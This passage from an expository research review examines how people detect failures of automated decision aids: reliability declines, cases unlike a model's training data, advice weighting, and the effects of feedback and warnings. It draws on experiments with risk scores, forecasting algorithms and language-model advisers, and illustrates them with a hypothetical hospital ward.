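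The good record made people more cautious about reporting a failure but no less able to detect one, which is clearer when the two aids are compared at the same rate of false alarms. People using the 90% aid reported a non-existent failure 9% of the time, a 5-point loss 55% of the time and a 10-point loss 94% of the time. If people using the 75% aid had been cautious enough to match that 9% rate, and the extra caution had lowered *a* but left *b* unchanged, they would have reported the same losses 31% and 68% of the time.

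The caution delayed reports when the loss was small. Interpolation between the fitted curves gives a typical participant an even chance of having reported a 5-point loss by about trial 72 if the aid started at 75% reliability, and by about trial 91 if it started at 90%. For a 10-point loss, the figures are trials 41 and 38, so there was no delay. Tan and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of the same experiment, which found that a high starting reliability made people slower but more accurate.

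### Why errors stand out more after a good record

A drop in reliability is easier to notice in a more reliable aid, in large part because its errors are rarer and vary less by chance. An aid that is right 75% of the time makes 25 errors in 100 trials, give or take about four, and a 10-point drop raises that to 35. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes only 10 errors, give or take three, so the same drop doubles the total and is much harder to mistake for bad luck.

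The average weight of evidence per case, D, expresses the same thing. For a fall from 75% to 65%,

$$D = 0.35\,\ln\frac{0.35}{0.25} + 0.65\,\ln\frac{0.65}{0.75} \approx 0.025$$

An ideal observer who wants 20-to-1 evidence needs about 121 cases to detect this fall, compared with 67 for a fall from 90% to 80%. For a 5-point loss, the figures are about 470 and 245. High reliability therefore makes each error more informative, which works against any complacency it causes.

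Participants were faster than this ideal observer because they settled for much weaker evidence. When the chance that they had reported a 10-point loss reached 50%, the cases they had seen favoured a decline by only about 3 to 1 on average for the 75% aid and 5 to 1 for the 90% aid. They again required more evidence against the aid with the better record.

Whether that extra caution is a fault depends on how common failures are. In this experiment the aid had become worse in two out of three scenarios, so there was little reason to be cautious. Even so, typical participants responded correctly, reporting a loss when there was one and not otherwise, in about 80% of scenarios with the 90% aid and 76% with the 75% aid.

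Lasting failures are probably much rarer at work than in this experiment, which makes caution more useful. Suppose only one aid in 20 has lost 5 points of reliability. At the reporting rates in this experiment, a report of failure would be right 25% of the time if the aid used to be 90% reliable, and 10% of the time if it used to be 75% reliable. A manager would therefore have more reason to investigate reports about the aid with the better record.

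The starting reliability also did not explain all the differences between people. When the aid started at 90% reliability and did not decline, a person one standard deviation more ready to report a decline than the typical participant had a 39% chance of raising a false alarm, compared with about 1% for a person one standard deviation less ready. A ward could therefore get very different warnings about the same risk score depending on who was on duty.

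### What the inspection task left out

The experimenters told participants to watch for a decline and gave them no other task. Participants checked every output, so the results concern how people weigh errors they have seen. They do not rule out that a good record makes people check less often, which would delay detection in proportion, as the earlier calculation with one case in ten illustrated.

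The experiment also had no unaided control group. Such a group could have inspected screens alone and been asked to notice, for example, that a new kind of glass made scratches harder to see.

Both records were also short. Tan and colleagues varied how good the record was but kept its length about the same, so someone who has seen a two-year record might still be much slower to notice a fall in reliability. That depends on whether people give old cases as much weight as new ones.

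### How people revise their estimate of an aid

Three experiments at the University of Western Australia followed people's estimates of an aid case by case. Students classified vessels on a map as one of six types and rated how confident they were. They then saw the aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and learned the right answer. After each vessel, they estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. The experimenters changed the aid's reliability without warning:

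| Experiment | Reliability of the aid |
|---|---|
| First, 120 vessels | 90% or 60% for 40 vessels, then 75% |
| Second, 160 vessels | Switching between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels, or 75% throughout |
| Third, 160 vessels | 90% for 40 vessels, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% again |

*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reported the second and third of these. Across all three, 240 students gave usable estimates. On average, their estimates followed the true reliability up and down but lagged behind it and did not fully catch up. The aid's latest answer also strongly affected the next estimate.

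The delta rule, a standard model of learning from experience, describes this kind of behaviour. A person who follows it compares each outcome with what they expected and moves their estimate by a fixed fraction of the difference:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \lambda\,(\text{outcome} - \text{old estimate})$$

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and λ is the learning rate. Forecasters use the same rule when they adjust a demand forecast by a fraction of the latest error.

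Take a person with a learning rate of 0.05 who believes that an aid is 90% reliable. One error lowers the estimate to 85.5%, and one success raises it to 90.5%. If the aid's true reliability falls to 50%, the expected estimate after *n* cases is

$$0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.95^{n}$$

The person's estimate of the aid's reliability is still 74% after 10 cases, 64% after 20, and 55% after 40. For a while, they overestimate the aid, even though they have seen every error and have not been careless.

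Under this rule, the length of the record hardly matters. Each new case reduces the influence of every earlier one by 5%, so the latest 60 cases account for about 95% of the estimate. Someone who has watched the aid perform well 40,000 times will change their mind almost as fast as someone who has watched it 100 times. A person who instead gives every case equal weight, and starts with a record worth 200 cases, would still estimate the aid's accuracy at 83% after seeing it get 20 of 40 new cases right.

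The students behaved much more like the forgetful learner. Researchers fitted eight models to each student's estimates, including the delta rule and a model that weights all past cases equally. For 83% of the students, one model clearly fitted best. The equal-weight model was the best fit for at most 9% of these students in any group. This counts against the idea that people let a long good record outweigh recent errors, at least when they learn the truth about every case. However, no student saw more than 160 cases, and someone who has used an aid for years may stop revising their estimate unless something striking happens.

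People also give extra weight to recent errors when they have other work to do. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, had people steer a simulated farm vehicle while an automated system warned them of collisions. The system's errors came in the first half of the session, in the second half, or throughout. The more recent the errors, the less reliable people judged the system to be and the less they trusted it. Older adults also adapted their behaviour to the system, but took longer.

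### Learning at two speeds

If people learn at a single rate, those who register a failure quickly also overreact to ordinary errors. In the maritime experiments, a two-speed version of the delta rule fitted better than any other model in seven of the eight groups. It assumes that people keep two estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes fast. They normally answer with the slow estimate, but switch to the fast one when the two are far enough apart to suggest that something has changed.

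In the group whose aid fell from 90% to 30%, the average learning rates were 0.04 and 0.31, and people switched when the estimates were about 29 points apart. Suppose that someone with these values starts with both estimates at 90% and sees two errors followed by a success:

| What the person sees | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Estimate they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 90% |
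| An error | 86% | 62% | 86% |
| Another error | 83% | 43% | 43% |
| A success | 84% | 61% | 84% |

The second error causes alarm, and a single success nearly dispels it. After a collapse to 30%, errors come so often that the alarm keeps returning. After a modest decline, the person may have a series of brief scares without ever adding them up. (These are average values, and individual students varied a good deal.)

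This is also why a person can have an accurate estimate without noticing a change. Their estimate can drift from 90% to 74% in response to the evidence without their ever thinking that anything changed. One of the eight models assumes that people keep their estimate until the evidence against it passes a threshold, then decide that a change has occurred and disregard what came before. Among the students whom one model clearly described best, this model was the best fit for between 9% and 37%, depending on the group.

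A model with no learning best described between 7% and 47% of those students. This was especially common when reliability dropped only from 90% to 70% and later recovered. Some of these students may not have been trying. Still, a good share showed little sign of noticing a 20-point drop that lasted 40 cases, which is larger than many real failures.

The delta rule may also explain the inspection results without any appeal to complacency. Even when nothing has changed, a delta learner's estimate wobbles around the true reliability *p*, with a standard deviation of

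$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\;p\,(1-p)}$$

With a learning rate of 0.05, the standard deviation of a person's reliability estimate is about 4.8 percentage points for an aid that is right 90% of the time and 6.9 points for one that is right 75% of the time. Someone who presses the "Failure" button whenever their estimate drops a certain distance below the level they learned in training would press it by mistake more often with the 75% aid, because their estimate varies more. For the same reason, they would report more of the small losses of reliability. A large loss would lower either estimate enough to trigger a report. Tan and colleagues found roughly this pattern, but they suggest it occurs because a good record makes people set a stricter standard for reporting. Their data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

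### Trust in aids that get worse or better

A decline in reliability is much harder to notice when people never learn the right answer. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 98 people judged whether pictures made of blue and orange squares were mostly blue or mostly orange. The split was 51 to 49, and each picture appeared for 1.2 seconds. An automated aid gave its recommendation first. For 45 people, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% in steps of 10 points over six blocks of 50 pictures. For the other 53, it rose from 50% to 100%. Participants knew that reliability might vary between blocks but got no feedback on their own answers or the aid's. They rated their trust every ten pictures.

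When the aid got worse, trust was high at first and declined only after a delay. The delay could be an effect of the aid's good record, but it could also be due to the lack of feedback. Participants could judge the aid only by how often it disagreed with them. Someone who judges 70% of the pictures correctly without help will agree with a perfect aid 70% of the time and with a 90% reliable one 66% of the time. Even an ideal observer would need about 800 pictures to get 20 to 1 evidence of such a small change, and each block had only 50. For someone who is right 90% of the time, agreement would fall from 90% to 82%, and about 100 pictures would be enough.

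The calculation also fits the finding that trust followed the aid's reliability more closely in people who were more confident in their own ability to do the task. Confident people are not always skilled, but people who can do the task well have a basis for judging the aid, as Bainbridge thought operators in manual control did.

Trust also declined in the group whose aid improved from 50% to 100%. Their accuracy rose with the aid's, so they must have kept using its advice to some extent. Rittenberg and colleagues ran a second experiment with 49 people, whose aid started at 70% and reached 100% by the fourth block. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off.

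A poor record may therefore do more to keep people from noticing an improvement than a good record does to keep them from noticing a decline. Errors reduce trust more than successes restore it, and someone who has stopped trusting an aid has little reason to keep comparing its answers with their own. However, no group used an aid of constant reliability, and trust fell in both groups of the first experiment, so boredom or the difficulty of the pictures may have caused part of the fall in trust in the group with the worsening aid.

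Rittenberg and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Yu and others in which people first worked through 30 trials with a perfect aid. Its reliability then dropped to 90%, 80% or 70% in blocks of 30 trials, in random order. Trust fell steadily during the 70% block but not during the 80% or 90% blocks. Thirty trials at 90% contain about three errors, so participants in that block had little evidence of the drop.

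Students in the maritime experiments learned every right answer, but a period of low reliability still had lasting effects. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, students who had experienced one gave lower estimates of the aid's reliability when it was high again. Slow learning alone would produce some of this effect. Students were also generally more inclined to accept the aid's advice when they thought it more reliable than their own classification, but this link weakened after a period of low reliability.

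### A record built up over hours

In a process-control simulation, forty people had longer to form an impression. They trained for three hours on a system that was either fully reliable or 50% reliable, then worked for two and a half hours with one that was either fully reliable or 60% reliable. If a good record makes people less alert, those who went from a perfect system to a poor one should have done worse than those who had used a poor one from the start.

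The training made little difference to performance or complacency. Current reliability mattered more. People performed worse and were less confident with the unreliable system, and they showed complacency with the reliable one. They could choose among six levels of automation. Most picked one that did most of the work but left the decisions to them, and most people rarely changed the level afterwards.

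This is evidence against a strong and lasting effect of a good record, but the study would not have detected a moderate one. If the experimenters divided people evenly, only about ten went from the perfect system to the poor one. A fall from 100% to 60% is also large enough for people to notice quickly, and a delay of a few minutes would barely affect an average over two and a half hours.

### Why the results differ

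Much of the apparent disagreement among these studies about whether a good record matters comes from what they measured. People had to conclude that an aid had failed before pressing a "Failure" button, and a good record made them slower to do so when the loss was small. They could estimate an aid's next answer without reaching that conclusion, and these estimates shifted within a few dozen cases whatever the earlier record. Trust ratings also reflect mood, effort and how capable people feel. Performance over a whole session can be much the same whether someone noticed a failure in the first minute or the tenth.

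The size of the failure also matters. Tan and colleagues found a delay when reliability fell by 5 points but none when it fell by 10. The process-control system's reliability was 40 points lower in the test than in training, when it was perfect. The argument that reliance slows people down predicts this pattern, since it implies that delays are worst when a failure is moderate. But the delay with the 5-point loss came with fewer false alarms, and after accounting for those, people with the more reliable aid were better at detecting the loss.

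None of these experiments tested a good record built up over years, such as a hospital risk score can have. People used an aid for a few hours at most, and several experiments gave them the right answer or made them check every case. Under those conditions, people seem to forget old successes quickly enough that a long record should not delay them much in noticing a fall in reliability.

On a ward, a long good record could still delay people in noticing a fall in reliability by leading them to check less. Under the delta rule, they revise their estimate of reliability only when they learn an outcome.

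## Whether people notice cases the system was not built for

People can sometimes doubt a prediction before they know the outcome. When the elderly patients arrive at the invented hospital, a nurse can see that a 97-year-old woman is unlike most patients on the ward and question the woman's score the same afternoon. If people pick up on clues like this, they could notice that new cases no longer resemble the old ones before the system makes a visible error.

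### Knowledge from outside the data

People might be good at noticing such cases because they know things that the system's inputs don't record. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting hip fractures that turned out to rely on which scanner and which technician had produced the x-ray. A radiographer who knows that a scanner is new has reason to doubt such a model before seeing any of its predictions. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (2022) argues more generally that intuition and expert knowledge can identify meaningful features of cases on which a model systematically fails. The areas it considers include recognizing facial expressions and detecting faked videos. This knowledge is like knowing that a professor has broken a leg, but it applies to a whole class of cases.

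However, a case that is unfamiliar to the system is often unfamiliar to the person too. A nurse who has rarely cared for a 97-year-old has little experience to check the score against, and so may rely on it more. Bogert, Schecter and Watson, in a paper listed in National Affairs' *Bias Training*, found that people rely more on algorithms than on other people's answers as a task gets harder.

A case can also differ from those the system was developed on without looking unusual to anyone. A nurse who moved to the ward from the clinic for the elderly would find a 97-year-old patient ordinary. The nurse would suspect the score only if they knew that the 40,000 admissions used to develop the system included few patients of that age.

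### Young defendants and short biographies

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) expected people to be good at spotting a model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. They tested this with three tasks. In the first, participants read seven facts about a defendant, such as age, offence and earlier failures to appear in court, and predicted whether the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. In the second, they used similar facts to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and decided whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

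Liu and colleagues created unfamiliar cases by leaving younger defendants and shorter biographies out of the training data. They trained the pretrial model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model only on those aged 26 or over, and the profession model only on biographies of at least 281 characters. All three were simple linear models, which add up a weight for each fact or word.

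Each task had 1,296 participants, all crowdworkers in the US, in six groups of 216. One group never saw the model's predictions. Two groups saw them for a few training examples, and the other three also saw them while they worked. Everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases in the main part of the experiment. The group without help and the model, judging the same cases, were right this often:

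| Task | People alone, familiar | Model alone, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar | Model alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Guessing would have been right half the time in the first two tasks. The model's accuracy fell more than people's did on young defendants, and people did better on short biographies than on long ones. These results support the idea that people lose less accuracy than models when cases change.

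People who had the model's help did not clearly outperform the model alone. On familiar cases, they did worse than the model in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, they did about as well as the model when judging young defendants, and a few groups did slightly better, by margins small enough to be due to chance. They did clearly worse than the model on short biographies. Seeing the model's predictions made people more accurate at identifying professions but did not change their accuracy about defendants.

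### Agreement with wrong predictions

People might still have noticed something that did not show up in their accuracy, so Liu and colleagues counted how often people gave the same answer as the model. In the pretrial task, people agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often for young defendants than for older ones, and they also agreed less often with its wrong predictions for young defendants. The reoffending task gave a similar but weaker result. In the profession task, people agreed with the model slightly more often on short biographies, and in most groups they accepted wrong predictions about equally often for both lengths.

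According to Liu and colleagues, people seem to recognise that the model is more likely to be wrong about young defendants. But in the pretrial task, people's judgments matched the model's predictions less often when the defendant was young in all six groups, including the group that never saw a prediction. That group cannot have been rejecting the model's advice, so most of the drop in agreement may have nothing to do with recognising that the model is less reliable for young defendants.

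On young defendants in the pretrial task, all three groups that saw predictions agreed with the wrong ones more often than the group without help did. Seeing the predictions therefore drew people towards the model's mistakes even on cases it was not built for. It presumably also drew them towards the model's correct answers, since their overall accuracy did not change.

It would have been very hard for participants to notice the problem from their disagreements with the model. The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how often unaided people matched the pretrial model on older defendants. If *A* is that rate, and people matched right and wrong predictions about equally often, as they roughly did, then

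$$0.609 = 0.684\,A + 0.316\,(1-A), \qquad A \approx 0.80$$

People and the model probably agreed this often because they used the same clues. In the pretrial task, most participants said they were influenced by the facts that best predicted the outcome, such as earlier failures to appear. If agreement falls from 80% to 70% for young defendants, an ideal observer needs to see about 106 of them to get 20-to-1 evidence of the fall, but each participant saw ten.

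They would therefore have had to see from the case itself that something was wrong, and intuition was an unreliable guide. In a pilot study, 15 students thought aloud and tended to reject predictions when the model's reasons contradicted their intuitions. One student thought drug offences were minor and refused to treat them as a warning sign. Another could not see why a violent offence made the model more likely to predict that someone would comply. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may behave better because they have more to lose. Because some patterns that look absurd are sound, a person who rejects every prediction that looks absurd will also reject some good ones.

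People also had little to gain from rejecting the model on unfamiliar cases. It was about as accurate as unaided people on young defendants and eight percentage points more accurate on short biographies. A sensible person who knew this would have relied on it less for short biographies than for long ones, but would still have relied on it. Measuring the benefit of noticing unfamiliar cases would require a model that does much worse than people on them.

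### When people rely on the model more

In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied covariate shift, a change in the mix of cases. They found that people relied on the model more on unfamiliar cases, although it did worse on them, according to the summary by Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*.

Participants' knowledge of the shift does not easily explain the difference from the results on defendants. According to Liu and colleagues, the people in Chiang and Yin's experiment knew about the shift, while the participants in Liu and colleagues' own study seem to have had no information about it. If anything, awareness should make people more cautious about unfamiliar cases, but it could have the opposite effect if people who know that a case is unusual also trust their own judgment less.

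How hard a case feels may explain more. People may rely on a model when a case feels hard to them, whether or not it is hard for the model. A two-line biography plainly contains little information, and Liu and colleagues suggest that their participants turned to the model when the text was too short for a confident answer. A 22-year-old defendant does not look harder to judge than a 40-year-old, because participants see the same seven kinds of facts about each. This explanation would also fit Chiang and Yin's finding if their unfamiliar cases felt difficult. In Liu and colleagues' study, however, people without the model's help were right about short biographies more often than long ones, so the small rise in agreement on short biographies may only mean that people and the model were both right more often.

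How people come to trust a model could also affect whether they notice cases it was not built for. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who have no information about a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure of. These will often be ordinary cases, which are common in the model's training data. A nurse who finds that a risk score matches her own view of 60-year-olds with pneumonia may then trust it for a 97-year-old, about whom she has no firm view. But all her evidence for trusting it comes from cases in which its background assumptions hold.

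How often people agree with a model is an imperfect measure of reliance, because it includes cases in which they would have given the model's answer anyway. Agreement can therefore rise or fall without any change in reliance. An experimenter can avoid this problem by recording each person's answer before showing the prediction, then counting how often they switch to it. If people notice when a case is outside the model's range, they should switch less often on those cases, after allowing for how unsure they were to begin with.

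### Judging groups of cases

People may do better when they can look at many similar cases together. Lai and colleagues asked 240 crowdworkers to decide where a model for detecting abusive comments could be trusted. They searched for comments containing a particular word, and most could see how the model had classified them. If the model seemed to work well on those comments, they added the word to a list. The model could then report only comments that contained a listed word. For half of the experiment, the model was trained on comments from the same online community, and for the other half, on comments from elsewhere.

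With both kinds of model, the lists raised precision, the share of reported comments that really are abusive. When the model had learned from the same community, combining it with the lists also did better than reporting every comment that contained a listed word. People also found some of the cases where the unsuitable model, which had learned from comments elsewhere, worked, but reporting every comment that contained a listed word did better than combining the lists with that model.

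Lai and colleagues also mention trying a version of their model on a Reddit forum, where it reported comments to the volunteer moderators. The moderators asked the researchers to turn it off because it reported too many harmless comments. Unlike a nurse with a risk score, the moderators could see that a report was wrong by reading the comment.

### Noticing a problem and still averaging

Someone can recognise that a system lacks an important fact and still respond too little. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call one reason for this naive advice weighting. A person who does it averages their own forecast with the algorithm's, and uses about the same weight every time:

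$$\text{final forecast} = w \times \text{algorithm's forecast} + (1-w) \times \text{own forecast}$$

The weight *w* stays roughly constant whether or not the person knows something that the algorithm does not.

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units tomorrow, but the manager knows that the council is closing the street and correctly expects to sell 20. If the manager gives the two forecasts equal weight, the final forecast is 60. This is better than 100, but the shop still orders three times what it will sell, even though the manager noticed at once that the algorithm's forecast was wrong.

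The same habit does harm on ordinary days. If the algorithm correctly predicts 100 and the manager has a hunch that it will be 120, the average is 110. Suppose that nine days in ten are like this and the street is closed on the tenth. The manager's average error is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 40 = 13 \text{ units}$$

Someone who accepted every forecast would be wrong by 80 units on one day in ten, an average error of 8 units a day. In this example, a manager who spots every closure does worse than one who never looks for them. A manager who used the algorithm's forecast on ordinary days and their own on closure days would make no error.

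In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to predict demand for 20 products and showed them an algorithm's predictions. As the researchers expected, people followed the algorithm too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

In a second experiment, showing people which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, reduced their error by 25%. A manager who can see that road closures are not among the inputs knows that the forecast does not account for one. In a third, the experimenters encouraged people to stop averaging and to use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which reduced error by 34%. The manager in the example would start from 100 and subtract the 80 sales lost to the closure.

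But showing people more of a model does not always help. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people who could see a model's internal workings were less able to detect and correct its sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A short list of inputs may be more useful because people can more easily see what is missing from it.

Naive advice weighting also makes it hard to infer from behaviour whether someone has noticed a failure. The manager gives the algorithm a weight of one half both before the street closes and after, so a researcher who measured only that weight would see no reaction. Someone who doesn't know about the closure and always guesses low could also reach the final forecast of 60. The researcher would have to ask people for their own forecasts and ask directly whether they think the algorithm has missed something.

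### Professionals and newer systems

The experiments on defendants, biographies and abusive comments used crowdworkers, and the models for defendants and biographies were simple. Nobody seems to have repeated them with judges or doctors, or with large language models. A judge has seen many young defendants and might recognise a prediction that makes no sense for them. Users of a language model may find it harder to tell which cases are unlike its training data, because few of them know what that data contained.

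Hoong and a co-author (2025) ran a randomised experiment on how loan specialists combine their own information with an AI risk score when judging applications. The specialists made better decisions when they saw the score only in broad categories than when they saw the exact figure or no score at all. They also differed considerably in how they decided. The finding suggests that experienced people do not automatically give an exact prediction the right weight, but it does not cover applicants unlike those in the AI's data.

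In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to the AI's predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they doubted the AI. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The researchers conclude that the best approach is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and give people the rest, along with its predictions.

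That policy would be risky where a system can make high-confidence predictions about cases it was not built for. A risk score that adds a fixed amount for every year of age adds more for a patient of 97 than for anyone younger, even if its developers never had data on such a patient. Her prediction may have very high confidence, so under this policy no nurse would look at her case. A separate measure of how closely a case resembles the data used to build the system could prevent this. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), people trusted health predictions less when such a measure was low.

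## Whether feedback, warnings and training restore detection

Telling people how the predictions turned out should help them notice failures sooner if they are slow because they never learn the outcomes. If relying on a system is itself the problem, they will keep missing failures even with this feedback. Several recent experiments gave people feedback on an AI's answers or withheld it, and the results help to explain why users of a system are slow. None of the experiments had an unaided control group that had to notice the same lasting change, so they cannot show that people without a system are faster.

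### Advisers with a record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with language models as advisers. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

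The researchers chose which answer the adviser would argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer:

| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser right so far | Half right so far | Wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
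| First, 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, 420 students | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third, 420 students | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Fourth, US adults online | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

(The figures for the third experiment leave out students who got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. Those for the fourth leave out people whose adviser was another participant.)

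In the first experiment, people learned the right answer each time, and four wrong answers in a row from the adviser cut the share who followed it from 95% to 61%. In the second, people did not learn the right answers, and the same record made no difference to how often they followed the adviser. The third experiment randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback and had a similar result. The lack of feedback therefore explains much of why people kept following the adviser after it had been wrong.

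The 61% may not reflect over-reliance, even though these people had just seen the adviser fail four times out of four. They were unsure about the fifth question, and their confidence in their own answer amounted to roughly a 60% chance of being right. Someone who initially expected the adviser to be right 80% of the time, and gave that expectation the weight of ten cases, would still put its accuracy at 8/14, or 57%, after four failures. Choosing between the adviser's answer and their own would then be close to a toss-up.

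People seem to start with high expectations of a language model. In the fourth experiment, they switched to the model's answer in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them, compared with 50% when the adviser was another participant. A good record then added little. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and is lost rather than gained, so without feedback little brings it down.

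### The first wrong answer after a good record

The third experiment comes closest to an assumption failure. Its fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), and every adviser argued for the wrong answer. This was the first failure for advisers that had been right four times.

With feedback, 67% of people whose adviser had just started giving wrong answers gave up their own correct answer, compared with 21% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback therefore protected people from an adviser that had always been wrong, but made them more likely to follow one that had just become wrong. The feedback was accurate, but it covered only past answers, and people assumed that the next answer would be like the previous four.

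This supports the argument that a good record delays detection, at least for the first error. The experiment ended after that error, so it cannot show how many more people would have needed to see. Participants also had no financial stake in their answers, and the models tested were GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed.

### Doubting an answer without doubting the adviser

People without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser argued for a different answer from theirs, they switched to it 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But in the fifth conversation, they followed the always-wrong adviser about as readily as others followed the always-right one.

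People saw anomalies without concluding that anything general was wrong, a distinction also used for the nurse and the risk score. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to call the adviser unreliable. When given one-line hints, people followed right and wrong ones about equally often (25% and 32%), so the discussion apparently exposed weak arguments.

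Students in the first experiment who got feedback on an always-wrong adviser rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them still followed it. They also could not tell why it failed. They thought it about equally likely that the adviser was making honest mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them, which was the actual cause. Someone who realises that a system has failed may therefore still report the wrong cause to the people who maintain it.

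### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

Lu and Yin found that people who get no feedback judge a model by whether it agrees with them on cases they feel sure of. In their first experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. The first 20 cases were chosen so that most people would feel confident and give the same answer. Three models each got 14 of the 20 right, but the first gave the majority's answer all 20 times, the second 14 times and the third only 8 times. The next ten cases were harder, and all three models made identical predictions on them. People still followed the first model more often than the third.

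The majority's answer was right in 14 of the first 20 cases, so the model that always agreed with it was wrong on the other six. The model that agreed least was right on those six but wrong on six others that most people got right. People relied on this model least, although it would have been the most useful check on their judgment.

The same problem would arise on the invented ward, because disagreement with the score can reveal a failed assumption only to someone who doesn't share it. A doctor who learned medicine with the old troponin test would misread the new one, and the score would be wrong in the same way. The two would agree as often as before, so the doctor would think the score worked as well as ever.

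In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people after the first 20 cases that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. People then relied on the model according to this figure, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer had a significant effect. This is an improvement as long as the figure is current. But a hospital that displays the accuracy from its original validation study may give staff a reason to disregard their disagreements with the score, and those disagreements could be the earliest sign that the model has failed.

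In a third experiment, people who had mostly agreed with a model on cases they were unsure about did not rely on it less after it contradicted them on cases they were sure about. Lu and Yin suggest that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough by such disagreements.

### Feedback that leaves beliefs unchanged

Telling people the outcomes helps only if they take them into account. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten cases of each. After every case, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. Of the 7,200 ratings, 67.3% were identical to the previous one, and 76.4% differed from it by less than five points.

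On average, the ratings moved about half as far as a standard rule for revising beliefs implies. This average combines many ratings that did not change with a smaller number that moved about 95% as far as the rule implies. A rating was more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person had expected.

Biswas and colleagues warn that a person's rating can stay the same even when their belief changes. People may round their answers, get tired of moving the slider, or revise their opinion by too little to report. For example, suppose someone who rounds to the nearest 5% rates an AI at 80% and gives that belief the weight of ten cases. One success should raise the rating to 81.8%, but they would leave the slider at 80%. One error should lower it to 72.7%, which they would report as 75%.

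Rounding is a weaker explanation for people whose ratings never changed over the 30 cases. At the end of a task, their ratings were about 30 points from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else. Someone who gave their first impression the weight of ten cases should have halved the gap after ten outcomes. These people may have stopped paying attention to the outcomes, or only to the rating question. In the maritime experiments, which also gave feedback on every case, the estimates of a good number of students showed no learning.

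People changed their ratings about as often after cases in which they had used the AI (30%) as after the others (33%), which gives little sign that relying on a system dulls people to its errors. However, people chose when to use it, and the screen showed the outcome either way. On a ward, someone who has followed the score may never look up the outcome.

Feedback can also teach people to correct for a misleading system, if they get enough of it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's stated confidence in each of 50 answers and asked whether the answer was right. The pictures the AI was supposedly judging gave no clue, so people could learn only from the feedback. When the AI was overconfident, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten answers to 87% in the last ten.

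In another group, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. That group's accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of its members still scored 60% or lower in the last 20 cases, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The new troponin test is more like the overconfident AI, because a positive result still means more risk than a negative one, though less than before. Feedback should be able to correct how people interpret that result. But Li and Steyvers' participants got feedback within moments, and their cases were much easier to tell apart than patients are. An ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time.

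### Warnings on unusual cases

A system can also tell people when a case is unlike its training data. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports an online experiment in which people adjusted an AI's predictions. Unusual cases, where the AI was extrapolating, needed larger adjustments than ordinary ones, but people who saw both kinds adjusted them too similarly. Their final predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind.

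In a second experiment, a warning on unusual cases reduced people's distance from the best prediction by 35% on average. An endorsement, which marked ordinary cases as ordinary, reduced it by 28%. Using both reduced it by 49%. If these reductions applied to the first experiment, people with both labels would still be about 25% to 40% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of case. In a third experiment, the labels also worked for cases just outside the range of the training data.

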